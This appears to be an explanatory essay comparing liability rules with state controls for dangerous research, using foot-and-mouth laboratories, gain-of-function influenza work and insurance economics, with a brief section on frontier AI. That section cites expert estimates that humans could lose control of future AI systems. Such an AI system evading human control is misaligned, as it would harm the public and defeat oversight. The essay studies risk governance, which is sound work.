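# Liability rules and state controls for dangerous research, from genetic manipulation to AI

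## What are the two ways of governing dangerous research?

Governments have two main ways to deal with research that could hurt people outside the laboratory. They can use liability rules, which make whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, or state controls, which set beforehand what research is allowed and on what terms.

Laboratories keep the foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle, sheep and pigs, to study the disease and make vaccines. An article of Switzerland's *Federal Act of 7 October 1983 on the Protection of the Environment* (1983), in force since 2004, makes a laboratory that handles disease-causing organisms in a closed facility liable for the damage they do. A farmer whose herd falls ill has to show that the laboratory's virus was the cause, but not that anyone was careless. If the cause cannot be proved with certainty, a court may accept the balance of probability. The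 laboratory avoids liability only if it proves force majeure, or gross negligence by the victim or a third party.

British law applies to a laboratory much earlier. Nobody may possess the virus without a licence from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and the application can take three months and may involve an inspection, according to HSE's *Specified Animal Pathogens and SAPO Licensing Requirements*. HSE can act before any animal falls ill. It prosecuted the Pirbright Institute, an animal disease laboratory in Surrey, over two incidents in November 2012 and January 2013 in a unit that held infected cattle, although no virus had escaped, as Farm Contractor & Large Scale Farmer reported. The institute pleaded guilty to eight breaches and had to pay a £22,350 fine and £50,000 in costs, according to MRCVSonline's *Institute fined £22k for foot-and-mouth failings*.

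Both countries combine the two methods. Swiss laboratories also need a permit for the riskier kinds of work, and British farmers can sue a laboratory for carelessness. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) argued that combining the methods generally works better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about risks and injurers too often avoid paying.

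### The legal instruments

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, under which an injurer pays only if he took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, he pays for the harm he causes however careful he was. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident liability, that strict liability is the exception and applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

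In his basic model, x is what a laboratory spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm an accident would do. The best level of spending for society, x*, makes x + p(x)h as small as possible. Under strict liability, the laboratory pays for both its care and any harm, so it chooses x*. Under negligence, a court sets the standard of reasonable care at x*. The laboratory pays h after an accident only if it spent less than x*, so it again chooses x*.

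In theory, then, strict liability and negligence lead laboratories to take the same care but to do different amounts of risky work. Suppose that even with all reasonable care, an experiment has a one in a thousand chance of an escape that causes £10 million of harm, so the expected harm is £10,000 per experiment. Under strict liability, the laboratory has to weigh that £10,000 against the value of one more experiment. Under negligence, other people bear it, so the laboratory will run more experiments than it would if it had to pay for the harm.

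A court also has to establish more under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a judge must establish the harm and its cause. Under negligence, the judge must also decide how much care was reasonable, which is hard for an experiment that nobody has done before. The model's sums above hold only if the laboratory can pay h in full. A laboratory that cannot is called judgment-proof.

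Two other instruments belong with liability, although both apply before any harm occurs. Compulsory insurance is a legal duty to hold cover, or assets of the same value, before starting an activity. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on Handling Organisms in Contained Systems* (2012) requires most laboratories doing riskier work to hold 20 million francs in cover or assets for injury and property damage. An injunction is a court order to stop an activity or make it safer. A neighbour who fears an escape can ask for one before being harmed, which is why Shavell calls the injunction "effectively privately-initiated regulation".

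Among state controls, a safety standard sets out how everyone must do a certain kind of work, such as which air filters to use, what training to have and how to treat the waste. A licence permits a particular applicant to do the work, and usually requires them to meet standards as well. HSE's guidance lists eleven conditions for the British licence for animal pathogens, covering matters such as risk assessment, transport and emergency plans, with one that deals only with foot-and-mouth virus. A funding condition binds only those who take the funder's money. A moratorium is a temporary halt to a kind of research, agreed among scientists or imposed by a government, while a ban has no end date.

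These categories overlap in practice. In 2014 the United States government paused funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Gain-of-function experiments give a biological agent new or stronger properties. The pause was a moratorium imposed through a funding condition. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) point out in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* that such rules apply to publicly funded research and to private funders who choose to cooperate, but leave other private research less constrained.

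| Instrument | When it takes effect | Who judges the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | After harm | The researcher at the time; later a court, which rules on whether the care was reasonable |
| Strict liability | After harm | The researcher; a court rules only on cause and amount |
| Compulsory insurance | Before work starts, with payment after harm | An insurer, through the premium and terms |
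| Injunction | Usually before harm | A court, at the request of a possible victim |
| Safety standard | Before harm | Officials, for a whole class of work |
| Licence | Before work starts | An official, case by case |
| Funding condition | Before the money arrives | The funder |
| Moratorium | Before harm, for a limited time | Researchers or a government |
| Ban | Before harm, with no end date | A legislature or government |

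### Before harm or after it

Controls that apply before harm occurs can take effect before the dangerous act or after it. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes between preventing an act, punishing the act once someone has done it, and imposing a penalty for the harm that follows. An inspector who refuses a licence prevents the act. The fine at Pirbright punished an act that had done no damage outside the building. A farmer receives damages only if the act has caused harm.

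The best time for the state to act depends largely on who knows more about the danger. Shavell gives the example of a live wire left exposed. If the state cannot tell how likely anyone is to step on it, it does better to wait and charge for the injury, because the injury is evidence of how dangerous the wire was. But if the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the people using it do not, the threat of a lawsuit will hardly change what they do, so the state should step in early, or at least tell them.

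Liability also costs less to administer than licensing when harm is rare, because courts and lawyers have work to do only when harm occurs, whereas a licensing office has to examine every applicant, careful or careless. That saving matters much less when the rare harm would be a disaster.

The argument from knowledge fits research badly. A virologist knows her experiment better than any official does, but she may not know its risk to the public well enough to justify leaving the judgment to her and letting a court deal with the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues observe that neither the scientists who apply for grants nor the people who award them usually include specialists in risk assessment or biosecurity (the protection of dangerous material and knowledge from misuse). They propose that an insurer or a body of expert assessors put a price on the risk and add it to the cost of the project.

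### What sets research apart from ordinary industry

Researchers often study something because nobody knows how it will behave, so they can't look up the risk of an accident the way a factory owner can look up how often boilers explode. The benefits are even harder to estimate than the risks. For an accident with a virus, analysts can at least list the steps that would lead to a pandemic and estimate the likelihood of each from laboratory records and models of how diseases spread. For the benefits, they often cannot name the possible outcomes. When the United States government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, the firm quantified the accident risk but only described the benefits.

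The benefits of research can be hard to judge even in hindsight. Critics of the project to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus complained that its promised benefits were vague. The researchers later argued that the work had helped in managing the 2009 influenza pandemic, which Farquhar and colleagues find plausible. An official ruling on the project in advance, or an insurer trying to price it, would have had very little evidence to use.

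The people at risk may have no dealings with the laboratory. A farmer downwind of a virus laboratory cannot bargain over the risk, as a customer can by refusing a dangerous product or demanding a lower price. Losses can also spread beyond farms. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*, a 1965 English case in which auctioneers blamed a laboratory for an escape of the virus, the judge remarked that such an escape "can foreseeably affect almost all businesses in that area". He mentioned hauliers without animals to carry, dairymen short of milk and merchants with no buyers for cattle feed. If a virus infects people, there is no obvious limit to who might be harmed.

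The benefits of research also spread, which complicates the case for making laboratories pay for their accidents. A discovery helps many people who never paid for it, so an institution that bore the full cost of its accidents but collected only a small part of the value of its successes would do too little research. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that judicial errors also discourage new ventures by making the outcome of litigation unpredictable. They conclude that where society gains more from innovation than the innovator does, it may be worth finding out in advance how risky a firm is and setting safety standards accordingly. State control is supposed to protect research in this case by telling firms beforehand what they must do.

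Farquhar and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that institutions will take too much risk if they do not bear it themselves. They describe the present position as a hidden subsidy, since governments and the public would cover the cost of a catastrophe. Both arguments can be right. But grants already reward research for benefits that spread to others, while no equivalent charge exists for risks that spread to others, so the worry about too much risk is somewhat stronger wherever public money pays for the work.

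When the state funds research, it can set terms that a private manufacturer would never accept from a customer, but it may also be liable for harm caused by the work. After foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in 2007, farmers sued the government-funded institute there, a private vaccine company on the same site, and the ministry that had licensed them both, according to the legal database InforMEA.

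Finally, a laboratory can do harm by publishing its findings, even if nothing leaks. Someone who reads how to make a virus spread more easily may do so on purpose, years later and in another country. Gryphon Scientific judged the risks of deliberate misuse to be at least as large as those of accidents, even without counting misuse of the published findings. Liability rules are poorly suited to this kind of harm, because a victim would have to trace the attack to a paper and then persuade a court to hold its authors liable for someone else's crime. Journals have not made up for this weakness. In a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals, cited by Farquhar and colleagues, none reported rejecting a submission on biosecurity grounds.

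### Three fields of research

In the 1970s, joining DNA from different organisms was called genetic manipulation in Britain and recombinant DNA research in the United States. Some of the scientists who developed the technique feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Governments therefore had to choose rules before anyone had seen an accident.

Research on dangerous pathogens and toxic chemicals involves undisputed hazards. The sharpest dispute began in 2012, when research groups described strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals through the air. H5N1 is often fatal in humans. Supporters expected the work to improve surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident or an attacker would start the pandemic it was meant to prevent. Chemists face a similar difficulty with nerve agents, which they study to find antidotes but which armies have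 used as weapons.

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Salib and Goldstein (2024) report in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, have compared the risks to those of pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite surveys of thousands of AI researchers that give an estimated 19 percent probability that humans will lose control of future systems, and that extinction or something comparably bad will follow. This estimate reflects expert worry rather than a history of accidents, on which estimates for virus laboratories partly rest.

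In all three fields, a government has to decide how long it can rely on making people pay for harm after it happens. Past a certain threshold, the plausible harm exceeds what the responsible institution and its insurers could pay. The question is whether governments tightened control over research on genes, germs and poisons because it had crossed that threshold, and whether AI research has now crossed it too.

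## When does liability stop protecting the public?

Liability protects the public only if laboratories expect to pay for the harm they do. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to administer.

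Liability suits everyday accidents on nearly all four counts, but it suits research laboratories less well. In one of Shavell's examples, a man chops down a tree in his yard and it hits his neighbour's garage. He knows the tree better than any official does, he can probably pay for the damage, and nobody doubts that he caused it.

### Which way the four factors point for research

In Shavell's model of liability and regulation, each party knows how much harm it could do. The regulator knows how common each level of harm is, but not which level applies to a particular party, so it sets one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for the safer parties and too lax for the more dangerous ones. This favours liability where laboratories differ a lot and understand their own risks. But Shavell also considers a danger that only the regulator understands. Under liability, parties that underestimate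 this danger take too little care, even if they could pay for all the harm.

A virologist knows her experiment but may not know its risk to the public. For routine work with a familiar pathogen, officials can learn enough to write a sound standard. For a new experiment, researchers and officials may both know little, so comparing their knowledge doesn't settle the choice between liability and state controls.

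The case for state control is stronger wherever an accident could spread, because the laboratory may be unable to pay for the harm. A laboratory can usually pay to clean up its neighbour's land after a solvent spill, but it could not compensate everyone who fell ill in an epidemic it started.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on the organism. If a cattle virus appears a few miles from a laboratory that keeps it, farmers know whom to suspect. Someone who catches influenza on a train has no idea where the strain came from. So this factor favours state control most for infections that pass between people.

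Liability costs less to administer than regulation. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) gives the example of a $2,000 sprinkler system that cuts a restaurant's risk of a $100,000 fire from 4 percent to 1 percent. An inspector spends $500 checking each restaurant for the system, while a court that checks only after a fire spends an average of $5 per restaurant. But that saving matters little for a laboratory whose accident could cost billions.

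The two factors that can defeat liability altogether are inability to pay and the absence of a lawsuit.

### A laboratory that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens when an injurer could do more harm than he could pay for. As before, x is spending on care and p(x) the probability of an accident. H is the harm and A the laboratory's assets. Society wants the laboratory to minimise

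x + p(x)H.

Under strict liability, a laboratory with assets smaller than H can lose no more than A. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)A.

The laboratory stops spending on safety when another dollar would reduce its expected liability payments by less than a dollar. If its assets are a tenth of the harm, it stops when another dollar would still prevent about ten dollars of expected harm to the public. The poorer it is, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none.

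Suppose an experiment could release a virus that would do $10 billion of harm. Better containment equipment would cost $50 million and cut the probability of a release from 2 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $200 million to $100 million. Society would gain $100 million for $50 million, so the laboratory ought to buy the equipment.

Under strict liability, a laboratory that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes considers only its own losses. It expects to lose 2 percent of its assets without the equipment and 1 percent with it. That reduction covers the equipment's $50 million price only if the laboratory has at least $5 billion in assets. A laboratory with $1 billion would spend $50 million to save $10 million. Most universities and biotechnology firms own far less than $5 billion, though the largest AI developers own more.

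Under negligence, assets of $2.5 billion are enough to make the equipment worth buying if a court would count it as reasonable care. A laboratory that buys it then owes nothing even if the virus escapes, so it saves the full 2 percent of A. Under strict liability, a laboratory that buys the equipment still has a 1 percent chance of losing everything.

That advantage may disappear in court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a careless injurer can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. In the example, half the releases would have happened anyway. If courts could tell which ones, a careless laboratory would pay only for the other half. The equipment would again save the laboratory 1 percent of A, so the laboratory would again need $5 billion before it bought any.

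The calculations also assume that spending on care does not reduce the assets available for damages. Shavell does this by treating care as effort that burdens the injurer without reducing his assets. If the $50 million came out of the laboratory's assets, the strict-liability figure would fall slightly, to $4.95 billion. When a release happened despite the equipment, the laboratory would have lost that money to the victims anyway, so the equipment effectively costs it a little less than $50 million. The figure under negligence would stay at $2.5 billion.

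Liability is even less effective at encouraging precautions that limit the damage after a release, such as testing staff for infection or keeping a vaccine ready. Suppose a $50 million emergency plan would leave the probability of a release at 2 percent but halve the harm to $5 billion. The plan would be worth as much to society as the containment equipment. But a laboratory with $1 billion would lose everything in either outbreak, so it has no financial reason to pay for the plan. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that an injurer who can reduce only the size of the harm takes either full care or none. By the paper's formula, a laboratory under strict liability would need $7.5 billion in assets before it paid for the plan.

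Limited assets also lead laboratories to run experiments that are not worth the risk. With the containment equipment, the experiment costs society $150 million ($50 million for the equipment and $100 million in expected harm). A laboratory with $1 billion skips the equipment and expects to lose only $20 million, so it will run an experiment worth $30 million to itself. If nobody else benefits, society would be better off without that experiment.

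Such a laboratory also has little reason to insure itself. Shavell gives the example of a man with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of cover. Seventy percent of his premium covers losses he could never have been made to pay. For a laboratory with $1 billion in assets that buys $10 billion of cover, the share is 90 percent. The laboratory may therefore sensibly choose not to buy insurance, though governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets.

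Scientists also have reasons other than money to be careful. They may be the first people a virus infects, and a release could end their careers. This probably explains why many laboratories with few assets are careful anyway. But a virus that harms only cattle gives staff less reason to fear for themselves, and the loss of a career is small compared with the harm of an epidemic. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison may work where the threat of damages doesn't, although imprisonment is costly for society.

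### A laboratory that nobody sues

A rich laboratory may also take too little care if it expects its victims not to sue. Shavell adds the probability of a lawsuit, q, to the model. Under strict liability, the laboratory then minimises x + p(x)qH, or x + p(x)qA if A is smaller than H. In the example, if victims sue after half of all releases, the laboratory needs twice the assets before it buys the containment equipment.

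| Rule | Assets needed if victims always sue | Assets needed if they sue half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Negligence | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Negligence, where releases that would have happened anyway do not count | $5 billion | $10 billion |

If victims sue less than half the time, no laboratory buys the equipment under strict liability. Even a laboratory that could pay the full $10 billion would save less than $50 million by buying it.

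Courts could correct for this by increasing damages. If victims sue half the time, a court could award twice the harm, and Dari Mattiacci and de Geest note that such a multiplier restores the incentive to take care. But it adds no incentive for a laboratory that cannot pay, since a $20 billion judgment would cost the laboratory no more than a $10 billion judgment that already ruined it.

A lawsuit also requires a victim who knows what hurt him. In a study of lawsuits against the asbestos company Johns-Manville, Hiller describes what can hide the cause of an injury. The illness may appear long after exposure, or in only some of the people exposed. It could have other causes, and the victims may be scattered and unknown to one another.

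An escaped respiratory virus would usually cause illness within days, so delay is a smaller problem than it was with asbestos. The illness would still be hard to trace to the laboratory, because many infected people would have mild symptoms or none, the illness might look like one already in circulation, and most victims would live far away. A toxic chemical that causes cancer decades later would be as hard to trace as asbestos. Even strict liability helps little in these cases, because the victim still has to prove what caused the harm.

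Johns-Manville delayed liability and sometimes escaped it. Hiller nevertheless argues that a corporation of that size at least had the potential to compensate people who fell ill long afterwards. A small firm might have closed by then.

### Moving dangerous work into smaller firms

In the model, a laboratory's assets are fixed, but a company can choose how much money to put at risk. It can hand a dangerous task to a small subsidiary or contractor. If something goes wrong, the smaller firm will go bankrupt and the company will keep its own assets.

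Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that companies have most reason to shed dangerous work to small firms when the harm is large and slow to appear, because a large potential judgment is worth avoiding and a long delay gives the company time to arrange its affairs. They examined the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, concentrating on work that exposed employees to serious hazards. They linked the changes in liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that companies might be shedding dangerous work on a significant scale.

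The evidence is suggestive, but it does not show why each firm was founded. A change in liability affects costs and prices throughout an industry, which could attract new firms that are not trying to avoid paying compensation. The study also concerned hazards to workers, not the release of organisms into the environment.

Research organisations could use the same arrangement. A university could put a dangerous project into a separate company, or a drug company could send it to a contract laboratory. Either might have good scientific reasons, such as the contractor's better equipment. But stricter liability would also encourage them to choose a contractor with few assets, and victims could then receive less compensation than before.

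Shavell suggests extending liability to people or companies that have assets and some control over the injurer. A court can sometimes hold shareholders liable for a corporation's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. A similar rule could reach a university that controlled its spin-off, or a company that directed a contractor's experiments. It would work less well against a funder that knew little about the daily work, because the funder would bear the loss but could do little to prevent it.

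### Using liability and regulation together

If liability is too weak, a government can add a minimum safety standard and rely on the threat of lawsuits to make laboratories do more where they should. In Shavell's numerical example, different parties could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each of them to spend $86.12 on care. If they have assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued, the government can lower the standard to $70. Fear of a lawsuit will still lead all but the safest parties to spend more than that, and the safest will overspend by less than they would under regulation alone.

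With assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of being sued, the best standard goes back up to $86.12. Liability is then so weak that nobody does more than the standard requires, and adding it to regulation brings no improvement. So Shavell's case for using both liability and regulation holds only while liability still affects behaviour.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) made a different case for combining liability with regulation, which applies even to firms that can pay damages in full and expect to be sued. Under a negligence rule, a firm has to guess what a court will consider reasonable. Extra care makes an accident less likely and improves the firm's chances in court if one happens.

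When a firm can predict the court's standard fairly well, a little more care may greatly improve its chances in court, so it spends too much on precautions. When the standard is very uncertain, a little more care hardly changes the likely verdict, so the firm spends too little. The economists use genetic engineering as their example of great uncertainty, where a court would have few earlier accidents to guide it.

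With a minimum safety standard, such a firm knows that the court will not accept anything less, so it takes more care. Kolstad and colleagues recommend setting the minimum below the ideal level of care, because the prospect of a lawsuit will bring firms up to that level. They also find that a minimum standard does harm if firms are already taking too much care. If victims have no chance of winning in court, Kolstad and colleagues favour regulation alone, set at the ideal level. They suggest this might apply to a harm so new that its victims and consequences are unclear, but which people suspect could be catastrophic.

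De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, report an objection to this theory from another economist, Schmitz, who asks why courts should be involved at all if officials know enough to set the ideal standard. There is a possible answer in their own model, where the minimum can lie anywhere within a range and still work. Officials need to rule out only the very low levels of care that a firm with limited assets would otherwise choose.

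In the containment example, suppose negligence applies and the laboratory has $2 billion. It will not buy the $50 million equipment, because without it the laboratory expects to lose only $40 million in damages, which is 2 percent of $2 billion. Now suppose the government requires one part of the equipment, which costs $20 million and cuts the risk to 1.7 percent. If the laboratory buys only that part, it still expects to lose $34 million in damages, for a total of $54 million. The laboratory will therefore buy the rest, which brings its total to $50 million and frees it from liability.

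A laboratory with $1 billion would stop at the minimum, because its total cost there would be only $37 million, so the government would have to require all the equipment. Even then, a laboratory that meets the standard pays nothing for the remaining 1 percent risk, so it may still run too many experiments. Requiring a licence for each experiment can deal with this if officials can judge whether the work is worth the risk.

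Economists disagree about whether victims should be able to sue a laboratory that obeyed every regulation. Shavell thinks they should, because a court examining one accident can consider precautions that regulators could not practically check everywhere. Schwartzstein and Shleifer worry that mistaken judgments discourage useful work, so they would let compliance rule out a lawsuit in some cases and reduce the penalty in others.

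When research is new, regulators are more likely to leave something out of the rules, and judges are more likely to misunderstand what happened. A smaller penalty for laboratories that followed the rules seems better than complete immunity, at least until the regulator has enough experience to know which precautions matter. Immunity would remove a laboratory's legal reason to act on a danger that it had noticed and the regulator had not.

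### Three levels of excess harm

These economists mostly compare harm with the injurer's own assets. Their theory also suggests, although this is not one of their results, that the right remedy depends on whether the harm exceeds the laboratory's assets, its insurers' capital, or what money could repair.

At the first level, the laboratory cannot pay for the harm, but an insurer or a parent company can. The natural remedy is to require the laboratory to buy insurance or to extend liability to the parent company. If the insurer charges the full expected cost of the harm, the laboratory will take all of that harm into account when it decides whether to run an experiment. Safety standards are still useful, particularly for precautions that the insurer cannot easily observe.

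At the second level, the harm exceeds what insurers could pay. Insurers may withdraw well before they reach that limit. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* describes the American market for pollution cover after the 1980 Superfund law on hazardous waste. By 1983, at least a dozen insurers were selling cover and more than 40 had set up a pool to spread the risk. By the end of 1984, reinsurers in London had pulled out, and only about eight insurers in the world still offered pollution cover, two of which covered heavy risks such as chemical plants.

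Insurers can also withdraw because they fear lawsuits over a product that works as intended. In 1976 the United States Congress authorised $135 million for vaccination against swine flu. According to Epstein's *Products Liability*, the manufacturers could not get comprehensive liability insurance. The concern was that people would sue over inadequate warnings of the vaccine's side effects, not that the vaccine would be badly made.

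Once insurers cannot or will not cover the harm, licences and safety standards have to provide most of the protection. The state may also have to compensate the victims. It could charge laboratories for that risk in advance, since many institutions that could never pay $10 billion could contribute to an expected cost of $100 million. Liability would remain useful for smaller accidents, which are likely to be more common.

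At the third level, no payment could undo the harm. A pandemic might kill millions, or an organism might spread so widely that nobody could remove it. Compensation could help the survivors, but the prospect of paying it would give a laboratory little more reason to be careful than the prospect of a much smaller disaster, since either would bankrupt it. The government therefore has to decide beforehand whether to allow the experiment, and a ban or moratorium becomes a serious option.

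A ban can also do harm, since the forbidden experiment might have led to a vaccine against the disease being studied. The case for a ban is therefore strongest when a safer experiment could answer the same question. Officials also have to judge, often with little evidence, whether the catastrophe is plausible, because almost any research would look unacceptable if a remote chance of unlimited harm were enough to stop it.

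One laboratory may do work at all three levels. The same team, with the same assets and insurance, may study a seasonal influenza strain and then propose to make H5N1 spread more easily. A rule based only on the institution's finances would treat the two experiments alike.

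## Can compulsory insurance cover what a laboratory cannot pay?

A government can require a laboratory to have a minimum level of assets before it starts an experiment, or it can let the laboratory make up any shortfall with liability insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) worked out how each rule affects how much care people take, and when each rule keeps out people whose work is worth the risk.

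### Assets or insurance

An asset rule excludes the people with the least to lose, who would take the least care. It does not make the others more careful, and it stops some useful work. The earlier laboratory, with $1 billion in assets, would not spend $50 million on equipment to halve a 2 percent chance of doing $10 billion of harm. Without the equipment, the experiment carries $200 million of expected harm. If the experiment is worth $500 million, society is still better off with it, but a rule requiring $5 billion in assets would forbid it.

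For this reason Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the harm. A laboratory with slightly less than $10 billion behaves almost as well as one that could pay in full. Letting it operate does very little damage, and some such laboratories will do valuable work.

Now suppose the laboratory's assets and insurance must total $10 billion, and the insurer can check whether the laboratory has the equipment. The insurer sets the premium to cover the expected cost of its share, so the laboratory pays for all the expected harm through the premium and its own losses. The equipment costs $50 million and saves the laboratory $100 million, so the laboratory buys it. The laboratory also runs the experiment only if the experiment is worth more than $150 million, as society would want.

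An insurer that cannot tell whether the laboratory has installed the equipment has to charge the same premium either way, about $184 million in this case. That leaves the laboratory with $816 million to lose, so the equipment would reduce its expected loss by only about $8 million, compared with $10 million without insurance. Insurance therefore gives the laboratory even less reason to be careful. But the premium and its own expected loss still total $200 million, so it will drop an experiment worth less than that.

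Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard. It is often worse for people who could have paid for the accident themselves. In another of Shavell's examples, someone with $200,000 faces a possible $100,000 claim. Insurance cover of $80,000 reduces what he could lose from $100,000 to $20,000.

Shavell shows that a well-chosen insurance requirement is better than the best asset minimum if insurers can observe how much care people take. If they cannot, either requirement may be better. Suppose an accident does harm of 100, and care costing 2.49 cuts its probability from 15 to 10 percent. People with assets of 50 take care, because it saves them 2.5 in expected payments, but people with assets of 20 do not. An asset minimum of 50 would exclude the second group and leave only people who take care. An insurance requirement high enough to discourage the poorer group would force the richer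 group to buy cover too. After paying the premium, the richer group would have too few assets left to make care worthwhile.

Compulsory insurance can also prevent useful work by people who cannot afford the premium. Shavell thinks this matters less for firms, which can borrow against future profits. But no bank will lend to a university laboratory against the value of a discovery, since most of that value goes to other people. Unless a funder pays the premium, the requirement may stop good research along with bad.

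### Adding the risk to the cost of a grant

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that the law require insurance for research that could cause a catastrophe. He expected insurers to demand safer methods. They might insist on a maximum-containment laboratory, or on altering a virus so that it could not grow in human cells.

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, turned this into a plan for gain-of-function research. An independent assessor would estimate the expected damage from each project, and the funder would add that sum to the project's cost. Suppose two influenza projects each ask for $2 million, and one of them has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Its expected damage is $1 million, so the funder would treat it as costing $3 million. The scientists on the grant panel would still judge the value of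 the research, but they would fund the riskier project only if they thought it was worth the extra $1 million.

In the insurance version, the legislature declares the research an "inherently dangerous activity", which makes laboratories strictly liable for accidents. Grant-holders must then buy liability insurance. An insurer that sets its premium too low will lose money, so it has reason to estimate the risk honestly. Many universities currently cover accidents from their own funds, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suspect that the universities' financial planners may never consider what a particular experiment could cost.

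In the other version, a body commissioned by the state estimates the risk and the laboratory pays a charge. The body converts deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, the figure governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing a death. The charge could go to the agencies that would have to deal with a pandemic.

A central charge works even where nobody could later be sued, for example because a terrorist had used a published method to make a virus. The laboratory would already have paid for that risk. But the assessors lose nothing if they are wrong, so they may give in to political pressure. The 2016 paper does not choose between the two versions.

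A charge encourages care only if it falls when a laboratory becomes safer. To save paperwork, Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting one price for a whole category of research. A laboratory would then save nothing by being safer than others in its category. They also suggest leaving recent accidents out of the calculation, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums after an accident, so that laboratories are not punished for reporting. But either rule would ignore some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous.

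The proposal also faces practical objections:

- **Cost.** Laboratories would have less money for research. Farquhar and colleagues answer that governments could raise research budgets to compensate, since they already bear much of the cost of disasters.
- **Research moving abroad.** A laboratory could move to a country without the rule. Farquhar and colleagues expect many researchers to prefer staying at leading laboratories, and suggest that top journals could demand proof of insurance before publishing some kinds of paper.
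- **Rich institutions.** In an online discussion of *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*, a reader argued that a creditworthy university should not have to insure. The reply was that liability might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, more than even a rich university could pay.

### What would a project cost?

Neither the 2016 paper nor the later article by Farquhar and colleagues calculates a price for a real project. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) contains the figures needed to do so. It cites Gryphon Scientific's estimates of the chance that American research on potential pandemic pathogens would accidentally start a pandemic, and of the deaths that an escaped influenza virus could cause. The table multiplies these estimates, assuming ten equally risky projects and a value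 of $10 million per life, a round figure of the kind American agencies use.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accidental pandemic per year | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 4 million | 80 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 80 | 80,000 |
| Expected cost per year | $800 million | $800 billion |
| Annual charge per project | $80 million | $80 billion |

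The death estimates are for natural influenza strains, so an engineered virus could do more or less harm. Covering deliberate misuse as well would roughly double the central charge, based on Gryphon Scientific's view of that risk.

Other experts disagree even more widely. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reports two estimates from the H5N1 dispute. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who opposed the experiments, estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per year of such work in one laboratory. Ron Fouchier, whose team had made one of the airborne strains, calculated that an accident would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. At $10 million per life, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate implies an annual charge of $20 billion to $14 trillion for one laboratory. On Fouchier's estimate, even a pandemic that killed 80 million people would add less than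 $25,000 a year.

There is too little evidence to settle the dispute. Williams, Lewis and colleagues note in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* that few data exist on how often laboratory accidents happen or how much harm they do. People accidentally exposed themselves or others to highly dangerous pathogens more than 50 times between 1975 and 2016, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, but none of the documented cases caused a pandemic. Analysts therefore have to estimate the most important step, from an infected worker to a worldwide outbreak, without a documented case to work from.

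This weakens the claim that pricing leaves funding decisions to scientists, because in practice whoever chose the risk estimate would decide whether the research went ahead. Few projects would survive a charge of $80 million a year, however good the science, but a funding panel would hardly notice one of $25,000.

### Where private cover runs out

Insurers could not pay for a severe pandemic. In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke reports asking reinsurance executives, whose companies insure other insurers, whether they could cover gain-of-function research. They said they could, but only up to losses that would threaten their companies' survival. He compares the estimated $16 trillion of economic damage from Covid-19 with the reinsurance market's $638 billion of capital in 2022.

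The $16 trillion matches a 2020 estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. They counted only US losses and included the value of lives and health as well as lost output, so the figure doesn't measure the claims insurers might have received worldwide. Even so, the US loss alone was 25 times the capital of the whole reinsurance market, which also has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and other risks.

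Pielke and Farquhar and colleagues therefore accept a cap on liability. In the example above, a $10 billion cap would reduce the annual premium for each project from between $80 million and $80 billion to between $20,000 and $1 million. But an insurer whose liability is capped, like a laboratory with too few assets, gains nothing from an emergency plan that reduces the damage but still leaves it above the cap.

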